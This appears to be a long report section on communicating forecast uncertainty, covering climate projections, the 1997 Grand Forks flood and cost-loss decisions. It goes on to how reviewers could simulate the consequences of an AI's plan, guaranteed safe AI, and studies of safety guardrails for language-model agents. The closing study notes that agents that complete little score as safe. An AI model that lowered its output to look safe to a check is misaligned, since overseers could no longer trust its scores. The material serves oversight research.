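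The best-known case is the projection that NASA's James Hansen presented to the US Congress in 1988. His middle scenario, which he considered most plausible, overestimated the later warming by about 54%. Forcing in that scenario grew 27% faster than it did in reality, mainly because Hansen's team expected more methane and halocarbons, the group of gases that includes CFCs. Correcting for this difference (1.54 divided by 1.27) leaves an excess of about 21%, which is within the uncertainty of the comparison. The correction also raises the projection's skill score, measured against a baseline of no warming, from 0.48 to 0.79.

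Correcting the forcing made some of the other projections look worse. Several models from the 1970s ignored the delay that the ocean causes in the atmosphere's response to greenhouse gases, so they warmed too much for a given forcing. The only greenhouse gas they included was carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two errors largely cancelled. The oldest of these models, from 1970, has a skill score of 0.84 for temperature but only 0.51 after the correction for forcing. The average score across all 17 projections is 0.69 on both measures, so the correction raised the number of consistent projections but not the average skill.

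The test is good evidence that models get the basic response of global temperature about right, particularly because the earliest projections were made when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. But "consistent" is a lenient standard when the uncertainties are wide, and the 17 cases are not independent, since three are Hansen's scenarios run with the same model. "No warming" is also an easy baseline to beat for projections from the 1990s, when warming was already visible, and a straight line extended from the recent past would have been a harder one.

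The correction also uses information that nobody had at the time. An official who relied on Hansen's middle scenario in 1988 would have planned for about one and a half times the warming that followed, however good the physics was. The uncorrected figure of 10 out of 17 is therefore closer to what users of the projections experienced than the corrected 14 out of 17, which measures how well scientists understood the climate.

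In a newer test, *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, Törnqvist, Conrad and colleagues (2025) examined the IPCC's central sea-level projection from the mid-1990s. It projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the following 30 years, and the sea rose by about 9 cm. The projection underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, but overestimates elsewhere partly offset this. Ice sheets could contribute far more later in the century, and an error in projecting their contribution may not be offset again.

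None of these tests reaches the end of the century, when warming may be well beyond anything observed. They also concern global averages, while most people who have to adapt need to know about their own region. The working paper *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation* argues that existing methods for regional projections underestimate the uncertainty because they explore so little of the possible error in the models.

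### Storylines

Some climate scientists prefer to leave out probabilities when they are this weak. Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018), in *Storylines*, define a storyline as a physically consistent account of how past events unfolded or how future ones plausibly could. They ask what would have to happen in the atmosphere and ocean to bring it about and what its effects would be, without assigning it a probability. The IPCC lists physical climate storylines among the key new topics in AR6.

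One kind of storyline describes how a past event might unfold in a warmer world. The most extreme daily rainfall becomes about 7% heavier for each degree of global warming, so a storm that once brought 100 mm in a day might bring about 114 mm after two more degrees. A city can run that storm through a model of its drains and see which streets flood. The engineers do not need to know how often such a storm will come, and people who remember the original can judge whether the city's plan for the heavier one makes sense.

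Another kind of storyline deals with disagreement between models. Zappa and Shepherd (2017) studied winter rain around the Mediterranean, where the average of the models hides large differences. Much of the disagreement came from how strongly the air high above the tropics warms and whether the polar vortex, the winds circling the Arctic in the stratosphere, strengthens or weakens. They described four storylines, one for each combination of large or small tropical warming and a stronger or weaker vortex. The region dries most when the tropical warming is large and the vortex strengthens. A water manager can prepare for that case without working out how many models project it, and scientists know which two quantities to watch.

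AR6 treated sea level similarly. Besides the usual ranges, it showed a separate curve for SSP5-8.5 that reaches 1.7 m by 2100 if the ice sheets become unstable. The IPCC rated this outcome as unlikely and had low confidence in the estimate, but included it because the damage would be so great.

Storylines resemble the clusters that ECMWF makes from its ensemble, but the clusters come with weights that ECMWF can check against the weather a few days later. Storylines also depend heavily on who chooses them, because they leave out any danger that nobody thought to describe. A vivid account of a flood can make it seem more probable than it is. An engineer can check whether a sea wall would hold in each of four storylines, but deciding whether another metre of wall is worth the money still requires an estimate of how likely the sea is to reach it.

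## Putting a distribution before someone who must decide

An engineer must decide whether to add another metre to a sea wall, however carefully a projection describes the uncertainty. A simple rule from the early twentieth century shows how to make such yes-or-no decisions using probability forecasts, though people new to the forecasts often object that they can't help with these. The rule also shows why different people need different warnings.

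### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a shopkeeper beside a river can put up flood boards and move her stock upstairs at a cost of C = 10,000. If she does nothing and the river floods, she loses L = 100,000. When the chance of a flood is p, protecting the shop costs 10,000 for certain, and doing nothing costs p × 100,000 on average. In the long run, she does best by protecting whenever

p > C/L,

which here means whenever the chance is above 10%.

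The factory next door also stands to lose 100,000, but its owner can protect the machines only by stopping production, which costs 50,000. His threshold is therefore 50%. If both owners get the same forecast of a 30% chance of a flood, each would lose 30,000 on average by doing nothing, so the shopkeeper should spend 10,000 on protection and the factory owner should not spend 50,000.

A forecaster who can only say "flood" or "no flood" cannot serve both the factory owner and the shopkeeper. If the forecast is "flood" and the factory owner acts on it, he spends 20,000 more than the risk justifies, and if it is "no flood" and the shopkeeper relies on it, she is 20,000 worse off on average. Anyone who issues a yes-or-no forecast has chosen one threshold for everybody, usually without knowing their costs.

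### What a forecast is worth

The same reasoning gives a measure of how useful forecasts are to a particular person. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, defines the value of a set of forecasts as

V = (E_climate − E_forecast) / (E_climate − E_perfect),

where each E is an average expense. E_climate is the expense of someone who knows only how often the event happens and therefore always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. E_perfect is the expense of someone who protects only when the event is coming.

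Suppose the river floods on 10 days out of 100. The forecaster gives a 40% chance of flooding on 20 of the days, 8 of which have floods, and a 2.5% chance on the other 80, 2 of which have floods. These forecasts are perfectly reliable.

| Total expense over 100 days | Shopkeeper | Factory owner |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Perfect forecast | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Acts at own threshold | 400,000 (V = 67%) | 1,000,000 (V = 0) |
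| Acts at the other's threshold | 1,000,000 (V = 0) | 1,200,000 (V = −40%) |

The forecasts give the shopkeeper two thirds of the benefit that perfect forecasts would. They are worthless to the factory owner because the probabilities never reach 50%, and he would lose money if he acted whenever she did.

Richardson calculated the value of ECMWF's five-day forecasts of more than 1 mm of rain in the winter of 2001–02. The single control forecast had a value of up to about 40% for users whose C/L was around 0.3, but no value for those below 0.2 or above 0.6. The ensemble's probabilities were worth more to every user and helped a much wider range of users.

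Real cost-loss ratios seem to be low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02–0.05 for orchards, 0.01–0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. Users with ratios this low should often act even when the event will probably not happen. The Brier skill score can understate a forecast's value to them, because it equals the overall value for users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For more than 20 mm of rain in a day, the ensemble's Brier skill was only 6%, but its value reached about 60% for the users it suited best, who had very low ratios. Those users also gain most from large ensembles. If someone should act at a 2% probability, a single member out of 50 is enough to reach the threshold, so Richardson finds potential benefits from several hundred members for rare events.

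The rule needs some adjustment in practice. If the flood boards would prevent only half the damage, the shopkeeper should divide the 10,000 by the 50,000 they would save, which raises her threshold to 20%. If a loss of 100,000 would bankrupt her, she may sensibly act at a lower probability. She also needs reliable probabilities. If floods given a 5% chance actually happen 12% of the time, waiting for a forecast of 10% means acting too late.

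Many decisions also involve more than a single choice between two actions. Stewart, Pielke and Nath (2001), in *Understanding user decision making and value of improved precipitation forecasts*, interviewed snow-clearing supervisors at five of the 23 maintenance facilities on the New York Thruway. The supervisors kept revising their decisions before and during a storm, calling in drivers and sending out some or all of the trucks. They worked by intuition and could not always describe their rules, but they would rather send trucks out unnecessarily several times than miss one snowfall, as people with a low ratio should. Stewart and colleagues had hoped to estimate what better forecasts would be worth to the Thruway, but the necessary data did not exist.

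### What people do with probabilities

The cost-loss rule describes what people should do, but psychologists have often found that people reason badly about probability. *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information in Weather Forecasts* (Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, 2006) tested whether ordinary people can use forecasts that include probabilities. Fifty-one students at Penn State University played a game in which they ran a road maintenance company for three 30-night months. Salting the roads cost 1,000 tokens a night. Failing to salt on a freezing night cost between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, depending on the day of the week, so the probability of freezing at which salting became worthwhile varied between 50% and 10%. At the end, the students exchanged their tokens from one of the months for real money.

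All the students saw the same temperature forecasts. One group knew only that the average error was about 2°F, a second group also saw the likely error for each night, and a third saw the probability of freezing as well.

| Information | Students | Expected profit per month (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit per month (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 17 | 14,180 | 46 | 14,530 |
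| Plus each night's likely error | 19 | 15,590 | 32 | 14,530 |
| Plus probability of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 34 | 14,690 |

Students given information about uncertainty made decisions with about 10% more expected profit and less risk. Their actual profits were hardly any higher, because everybody faced the same 90 nights and some poor decisions happened to turn out well at the temperatures on those nights. Expected profit is the fairer measure of a decision, for the same reason that a single outcome is a poor test of a forecast. Telling students the probability of freezing made no significant difference if they also knew the forecast's likely error.

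In a larger version of the game, LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, also measured trust. He analysed the decisions of 284 psychology students over 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 and a freezing night without salt cost $6,000, so the threshold was 17%. Some students saw only the temperature forecast, and others also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group saw advice from a computer, which recommended salting whenever the chance was at least 17%. The forecasts in one half of the game had twice the average error of those in the other half. These are the results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate half first:

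| Forecast | Average shortfall from the best decisions, per night | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.1 |
| Plus advice | $293 | 2.2 |
| Plus percentage | $223 | 2.6 |
| Plus days out of 100 | $205 | 2.8 |

Both groups with probabilities made significantly better decisions than the group with only a temperature, and trusted the forecasts more. The advice group would have had no shortfall if they had followed the advice every night, but they often ignored it and did not do significantly better than students without it. A conference abstract on the same question, *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, reports that advice with probabilities worked no better than probabilities alone.

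The benefit has limits. Among the 134 students who saw the less accurate forecasts first, the format made no significant difference to decisions or trust. And when the chance of freezing was only 17–23%, students who saw it as a percentage wrongly left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. The students with percentages still did better overall, partly because they wasted less salt on nights when the chance was below 17%. Only two of the 155 students with probabilities described working out anything like a cost-loss ratio, and those who reported a cut-off mostly put it near 30%. So people can use a probability without training, but many will fail to take precautions against a serious loss when its probability is fairly low.

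Both experiments used students, simple games and reliable forecasts, but reviews of the wider research suggest similar conclusions. *Communicating Uncertain Climate Futures* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 systematic reviews of how people understand risks. One of these, *Communicating Probability Information in Weather Forecasts* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2022), concluded that the public can understand forecast probabilities if someone explains them carefully. It also found common mistakes, such as assuming that the risk is highest at the end of the period a forecast covers.

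Craig and colleagues found across 17 reviews that bar charts and icon arrays helped people understand risks. An icon array might show a 30% chance as 100 small figures, 30 of them coloured. Few of the reviews had looked at the box plots and plumes that climate scientists use most. Twelve were about health, and most of the studies came from North America and Europe, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to a farmer in Kenya reading a climate projection.

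### Words and numbers

Many organisations prefer words such as "likely" because a number can seem falsely precise. The IPCC's scale gives each such word a probability range, but it works only if readers know the ranges and use them.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of this with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports that contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw the numerical range next to the term in every sentence, for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

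In all 25 samples, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting each term's probability range in the sentence brought the estimates closer to the definitions and helped people tell the terms apart. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news report on the study, the share of people who interpreted the terms as the IPCC does rose from 27% to 40%. That is a large gain for such a small change, but most readers still interpreted the terms differently from the IPCC, even with the definitions beside them.

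Part of the trouble is that the IPCC's definitions don't match ordinary usage. Budescu and his colleagues derived new ranges from how Americans said they use the four terms in daily life, then applied them to the answers from Britain and Australia. About 40% of those answers were consistent with the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Budescu recommends redefining the terms, removing the overlaps between them and always printing a number. Redefining the terms would make "very likely" mean different things in older and newer reports, a problem that printing a number avoids.

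The choice of word also affects whether people believe the scientists. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read that a climate outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. They took both phrases to mean about a 20% chance, but 48% thought that a scientist who said "unlikely" was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Asked to name a sea-level rise that fitted the phrase, 60% of those who had read "unlikely" picked one that no model had produced, compared with 11% of the others.

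In another of the experiments, 802 people inferred more agreement among scientists from "a small probability" and "10–33%" than from "unlikely". The wording did not affect how concerned they were, but it may affect what people do. In an earlier study that Juanchich and colleagues cite, players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was said to have "a small probability".

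### Grand Forks, 1997

The Red River of the North runs between Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The winter of 1996–97 brought exceptional snow, and the US National Weather Service recognised early that a serious flood was possible. In an outlook issued on 27 February, it forecast that the river's crest, or highest level, would be 47.5 feet with no further rain or snow and 49.0 feet with a normal amount. The record, from 1979, was 48.8 feet.

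The projections covered two scenarios, neither of which was a wet spring. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology*, part of its review of the flood, acknowledges this gap. The service repeated the figures twice in March. Then a blizzard on 5 and 6 April brought one to three inches of precipitation (rain or melted snow) and disrupted data collection. According to the service's chronology, forecasters stopped mentioning the condition of normal precipitation on 6 April because the total was already above normal. They kept the figure of 49 feet for another week.

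| Date in April | Forecast crest (feet) |
|---|---|
| 13 | 49.0 |
| 14 | 50.0 |
| 16 (evening) | 50.0–50.5 |
| 17 (evening) | 51.5–52.0 |
| 18 (morning) | 53.0 |
| 18 (evening) | 54.0 |

Emergency crews kept adding "just one more foot" to the levees until it was too late to move their resources to critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods. The levees failed on 18 April, when the river was between 51.6 and 53.0 feet. The river crested at 54.35 feet, more than five feet above the outlook. The flood forced most of the two cities' 60,000 people from their homes, and a fire destroyed 11 buildings. Damage in the area was about $3.6 billion. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* reports no deaths directly caused by the flooding.

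"We were protected to 49 feet," East Grand Forks's mayor, Lynn Stauss, recalled in the Associated Press's *Lessons from the flood* (2007). Forecasters had generally warned that the outlook was uncertain, but they gave no numbers for the uncertainty. In interviews after the flood, Roger Pielke found that some officials had treated 47.5 to 49 feet as the full range of possible crests, some had treated 49 as a maximum, and some had expected exactly 49. Others allowed for an error of one to six feet. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, which quotes his analysis, uses earlier flood predictions to put the uncertainty at about 10%, which is nearly five feet for a 49-foot crest.

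The forecasters' own record would have corrected the worst of these misreadings, because the river had reached or passed the higher figure, which many people took for a ceiling, almost half the time. The National Weather Service's *Service Delivery* counts 12 outlooks for East Grand Forks since 1980 in which the river could be compared with that figure. The river reached or passed it in 6 of them, including 1997, so in February of that year the count would have been 5 out of 11.

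If we roughly estimate the city's risk by treating the 10% as the standard deviation of a bell curve around 49 feet, the crest had about a 27% chance of exceeding 52 feet and about a 15% chance of exceeding 54 feet. With $3.6 billion at stake, a 15% chance is an expected loss of about $540 million. The outlook had helped the US Army Corps of Engineers obtain $8 million for early flood defences. Nobody can say whether more money would have held the river back, but the risk justified spending much more on any measure that could have.

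An ensemble might not have been enough either. The Weather Service could already run its river model with many possible sequences of weather, and did so that spring for the Des Moines River but not for the Red River. Those sequences would have covered a late blizzard. But much of the error came from converting the river's flow into its height. The forecasters had extended the conversion curve beyond any flood on record, and it did not properly account for the river's very gentle slope or for the bridges. If every ensemble member had used that curve, all of them would have been too low. A comparison of past outlooks with past crests includes errors from every source, so it is worth showing beside an ensemble.

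### Good forecasts that people did not act on

At Grand Forks people acted on a forecast that turned out to be wrong, but in other disasters many people stayed where they were despite a good forecast. When Hurricane Sandy approached New York in October 2012, weather services had been running ensembles for 20 years and the news had covered the storm heavily. The city ordered people to leave the low-lying areas most exposed to coastal flooding. LeClerc cites an official report in which only 33% of the residents interviewed in the most exposed zone said they had left. Four years earlier, 40% of residents on the Gulf Coast had stayed despite orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike and warnings of "certain death".

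LeClerc attributes many of the deaths in recent disasters to poor decisions by people in danger. The evacuation figures do not establish this, because they do not show why people stayed. Some may have had no transport or nowhere to go, and others may have remembered an earlier evacuation that proved unnecessary. An evacuation order also gives advice without a probability, a format that did little to help LeClerc's students. But a more accurate forecast of the storm would hardly have changed these people's behaviour, although a more accurate forecast could have made a great difference at Grand Forks. After a disaster, it is therefore worth asking separately whether the forecast was wrong, whether people knew how wrong it could be, and whether they were able and willing to act.

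### Does the public want certainty?

Some officials ask for less uncertainty. At a meeting of American meteorologists in 2013, Major General Michael Walsh of the Army Corps of Engineers complained about forecasters who offered 61 models of a storm's track. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. The people interviewed after the Red River flood disagreed about what they wanted. Some wanted a single best estimate, some wanted a narrow range, and some wanted a full set of probabilities. Others wanted a range but said they would use only its highest value.

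The experiments give little support to the idea that the public as a whole wants certainty. LeClerc's students put more trust in forecasts that included a probability, at least if their first experience of the forecasts was good. People also add their own uncertainty when a forecaster leaves it out. Students who saw only a temperature most often reported salting at 34°F, two degrees above freezing, so they evidently did not take the forecast literally. In the experiments by Juanchich and colleagues, a numerical range did not make scientists seem divided.

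Walsh's complaint is compatible with these findings, because he was objecting to a pile of model runs. The chance that a particular levee will overflow is a single number that still includes the uncertainty, and it is about as directly useful for a decision as a forecast can be.

### What a usable summary contains

A summary should define events by what the decider stands to lose. For Grand Forks in February 1997, the most useful event to forecast was the river rising higher than the levees could hold at any time before the end of the spring flood. An engineer can work out the probability of that event from a distribution of crests, but a mayor needs to see it directly. The summary should state the period explicitly, since people misread forecast periods. If users have different thresholds, it should give probabilities for several levels and let them choose. A reviewer deciding whether to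 approve an AI's plan would likewise need the probabilities of specific harms.

The summary also needs a baseline, so that readers can tell whether the risk is unusual. In Grand Forks, most people could compare the outlook only with the record flood of 1979. The outlook was just 0.2 feet higher, and because the city had survived that flood, many people felt ready for this one.

Forecasts should put numbers beside their words, because even careful readers differ over what "likely" means. When the probability of serious harm is low, it also makes sense to print the user's own threshold next to the forecast, since hardly any of LeClerc's students worked theirs out. None of these experiments tested printing the threshold, and the poor results for advice are a reason to test it before relying on it.

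Finally, the summary should show how earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out. Using only what forecasters could have known in February 1997, an outlook for East Grand Forks might have read:

> With normal rain and snow from now on, we expect a crest of about 49 feet. After 5 of our last 11 outlooks, the river reached or passed the crest we had forecast. Past errors suggest roughly a one-in-four chance of a crest above 52 feet.

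The one-in-four figure depends on the assumed bell curve, and 11 outlooks are too few to check that assumption, but they do show that 49 feet was not a maximum.

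## Producing a distribution of consequences for an AI's plan

A useful review of an AI's plan would give the people deciding on it two distributions of consequences, one for if they approve the plan and one for if they don't. Each would list the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Reviewers can prevent the plan's consequences by rejecting it, so they also need to know what would happen without it. The forecasters at Grand Forks had to predict only how high a river would rise, since nobody in the city could change the amount of snow upstream.

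The procedure below was invented for this report, although most of its parts come from weather and climate forecasting. In the fictional example, an AI proposes that all the hospitals in a region buy their intravenous fluids from a single supplier, because one large contract would be cheaper than several small ones.

1. The reviewers decide which outcomes matter before anyone runs a model. They choose a long shortage, in which at least one hospital has too little fluid for more than two weeks during the first year, and a catastrophe, in which every hospital runs out at once.
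2. They list the facts about the present that nobody knows exactly, such as how much stock each hospital holds and how reliable the supplier's factory is. Each run uses a different set of plausible values, just as the members of a weather ensemble start from different states.
3. They gather several world models, which are models that predict what state of the world follows from an action. Here there are four, and they differ in how the other suppliers react to losing the region's business.
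4. They run every combination of facts and model twice, once with the plan and once without it.
5. They compare the results with past cases and correct any systematic error.
6. They report the probability of each outcome with and without the plan, and describe a few complete runs, including the worst.

Weather forecasters already vary the starting state, correct their results and pick representative members of the ensemble. Climate scientists already use several models and compare runs under different policies. Researchers have run a simulated world with and without a single change, though only in a strategy game. No one has tested whether these methods would work together on a real plan.

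### A shortage in 14 runs out of 200

Suppose the reviewers make 200 pairs of runs, 50 with each model, and count the long shortages.

| Other suppliers' reaction to the plan | Pairs of runs | Shortages with the plan | Shortages without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep producing as before | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| They produce less | 50 | 2 | 1 |
| They sell elsewhere | 50 | 3 | 2 |
| They close for good | 50 | 8 | 2 |
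| All models | 200 | 14 (7%) | 6 (3%) |

The plan seems to raise the risk by 4 percentage points, but both percentages contain sampling error. If all the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.07 × 0.93/200 + 0.03 × 0.97/200) = 0.0217,

or about 2.2 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side, which gives −0.3 to 8.3 points. On this evidence, the plan might not raise the risk at all.

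The reviewers can narrow the interval without any more runs if both runs in a pair share the same random conditions. If a fire closes the supplier's factory in March in one run, it does so in the other as well. Suppose that 5 of the 6 shortages without the plan then also happen with it. That leaves 9 pairs with a shortage only under the plan and one pair with a shortage only without it. In the other 190 pairs the plan makes no difference. The standard error is now

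√(((9 + 1)/200 − 0.04²)/200) = 0.0156,

and the interval is 1.0 to 7.0 points. With independent runs, it would take about 390 in each set to do as well.

Statisticians call this method common random numbers. It works only if the same conditions tend to cause shortages both with and without the plan. If none of the six shortages had occurred in both runs of a pair, the interval would have been as wide as before. The programmer must also give each kind of event its own stream of random numbers. Otherwise, one extra delivery under the plan could shift every later draw, and the fire would happen in only one of the two runs. In a chaotic model, the two runs diverge even then, so the method helps most with events that the plan can't influence, such as storms and fires.

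The reviewers need to compare the extra risk with the plan's savings. If the contract saves 2 million a year and a long shortage costs 60 million, 4 extra points of risk cost 2.4 million a year on average, slightly more than the saving. But the interval of 1.0 to 7.0 points corresponds to a cost of 0.6 to 4.2 million a year, so the reviewers can't tell from the simulation whether the savings outweigh the risk.

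The rows of the table may be more useful than the total. Most of the extra shortages come from the model in which the other suppliers close for good, because then nobody can step in when the factory stops. Fifty runs per model are too few to measure that risk well, but reviewers can use them to decide what to investigate next. They could find out whether the other suppliers depend on this contract, or have the AI revise the plan to keep a fifth of the orders with those suppliers and then rerun the simulation.

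Correcting against past cases could change the answer. Suppose records from this region and similar ones show a long shortage in 6% of years, twice the 3% in the runs without the plan. Doubling both percentages gives 14% with the plan and 6% without it, a difference of 8 points. The extra risk would then cost 4.8 million a year, more than twice the saving. But the records contain no year in which the region followed the plan, so they are much better evidence for doubling the 3% than for doubling the 7%.

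### No catastrophe in 200 runs

Suppose none of the 200 runs with the plan contains a catastrophe. If the probability of a catastrophe in the models is p, the chance that none of 200 independent runs contains one is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1.5%, so the reviewers can say with 95% confidence that the probability in the models is below about 1.5%. For other numbers of runs, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

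A bound of 1.5% is not very reassuring. If a catastrophe would cost a billion, a 1.5% chance of one is an expected loss of 15 million, over seven times what the contract saves. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs.

Reviewers can set a tighter limit on the probability of catastrophe from dangers they can name. Suppose an earthquake has a 1% chance of destroying the factory in any year. Reviewers could make 200 runs that all start with the earthquake. If none ends in catastrophe, the probability of a catastrophe by this route is below 1% × 1.5%, or 0.015%. This limit doesn't cover routes that nobody thought of.

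The bound also applies only to the models. If there is a 5% chance that all four models leave out something important, and a 2% chance of catastrophe in that case, this alone adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk, and more runs would not reduce it.

Real-world tests have a similar limit. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without needing its test driver, and concludes that it probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the bound at 95% confidence is higher, at about three failures per million miles. The paper adds that its conclusion may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them.

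### Proving a bound

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger evidence than tests can give, so they propose "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that others can check. For the hospitals, the specification might require the chance of a long shortage to stay below 5%. An ensemble would estimate that chance, while the verifier would have to show that it is below 5% in the world model.

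"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data is near the bottom. Above it are learned causal models, then learned causal models that human experts have fully audited, and then models proved consistent with the laws of physics. The paper also ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. An ensemble of random runs is closest to the middle of the scale, where a method would cover every case if it ran forever. Strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the verifier can also calculate how much it has not covered after a limited time.

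People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a set of possible behaviours without giving them probabilities, and requiring the plan to be safe under every one. In the hospital example, the reviewers would then use the 16% shortage rate from the model in which the other suppliers close (8 of 50 runs), instead of the 7% average across all four models. This avoids guessing how likely each reaction is, but if the set includes enough bad reactions, no plan will pass.

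One objection is that the world is too complex or chaotic for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this comes to 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. The guarantee stays honest, but for a long plan it may be too weak to justify approval.
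- An AI that could endanger humanity by carrying out complicated plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. At most, this shows that a good model could exist inside a powerful AI, and people might still be unable to check it. An AI could also do great harm with a plan that was never likely to work.
- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least states them. That is true, but some approaches need fewer assumptions. A rule that the AI may not place orders itself requires much less knowledge than a forecast of the market for intravenous fluids.

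Critics also argue that a model good enough to recognise harm would have to be about as capable as the AI it checks. It would then be too complex for people to understand, and proofs about it would take too much computing. To approve software, for example, the model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered security flaw, or else reject everything. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, since they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate. They answer that a model needs only enough detail for its specification, and they think proofs are feasible for narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. The hospital plan falls between these cases, because stock levels are easy to model but competitors' decisions are not.

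Another possibility is to extract the world model from the AI. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. Their method repeatedly makes the agent choose between two goals. Its choices reveal which goal is more achievable, and from these one can work out the probability P that an action leads to a given state. The error is at most

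√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With n = 101 and δ = 10%, a probability of 50% has an error of at most 7.5 points. For a probability of 0.1%, the limit is 0.47 points, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very competent without having learned how likely rare disasters are. The proof also assumes a finite world whose rules never change and which the agent can observe completely.

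### How well AI systems predict consequences

The best results come from a setting with many past cases. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict a machine-learning program's output, including its error messages and final score, without running the program. They trained it on 497,056 programs with known results. On 1,700 other programs, its predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best much larger model without this training.

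A simple baseline, copying the score of the most similar past program, came within 5% of a program's true score 55.6% of the time. The trained model did so 78.1% of the time, and the better of the large untrained models 18.6%. The untrained model was therefore less accurate than the baseline, like a weather forecast that is less accurate than climatology. The test programs came from the same 17 tasks as the training programs, so the study doesn't show how well the trained model would do on a new kind of task.

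Ko and colleagues also used the model to guide an AI agent that writes such programs. The agent actually ran a program when the model's confidence was low. It also ran every program whose predicted score was the best so far, to avoid choosing one only because its prediction was too optimistic. The agent's average performance rose by up to 22.1%, and it spent less time on real runs.

Plans often combine actions that nobody has tried together. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested whether a world model benefits from representing causes and effects explicitly. The tests used seven artificial systems, each with 10 or 20 quantities that influence one another. In each of 300 episodes per system, a planner simulated six possible actions three steps ahead, discarded any that would push a certain quantity past a safety limit, and did nothing if none was left. All the actions in an episode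 faced the same random disturbances, as in the paired hospital runs.

The table shows how often planners broke the limit, scaled so that 0 is the rate for a planner that uses the system's true rules and 1 is the rate for a planner that assumes nothing will change.

| Test | Causal model | Best other model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 quantities, one change at a time | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 quantities, two changes at once (never seen in training) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
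| 20 quantities, one change at a time | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The difference in the first row could be due to chance. The advantage is clearest for the new combinations, where the causal model was safer than each other model in at least 13 of 15 paired comparisons. But this advantage depended on Madapathi specifying which quantities the model tracked. When the model had to identify the variables itself, it scored 0.68 on the first test, worse than all the others. An earlier version of the paper reported a 36-fold improvement in safety, but Madapathi withdrew that claim after finding that the model had learned no causal links.

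Good predictions also have to lead to better decisions. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, gave four language-model agents a world model that predicts whether an action will break a safety rule. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions they could ask for, or with a mandatory check that blocked actions predicted to be unsafe. These are the scores out of 100 for digital office tasks:

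| Agent | Safety, no predictions | Safety, optional | Safety, mandatory | Completion, no predictions | Completion, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Optional predictions made two of the agents less safe. The mandatory check made all four safer but used about six times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. In a second test, with simulated household tasks, the check raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed safely from 20% to 33% but lowered it for the other three agents.

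The gains on office tasks may depend little on the content of the predictions. When Zhao and colleagues replaced that content with irrelevant material, Qwen's safety score rose further, to 88.6, while its completion score fell to 71.9. When they inverted the predictions, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score is hard to interpret without the completion score.

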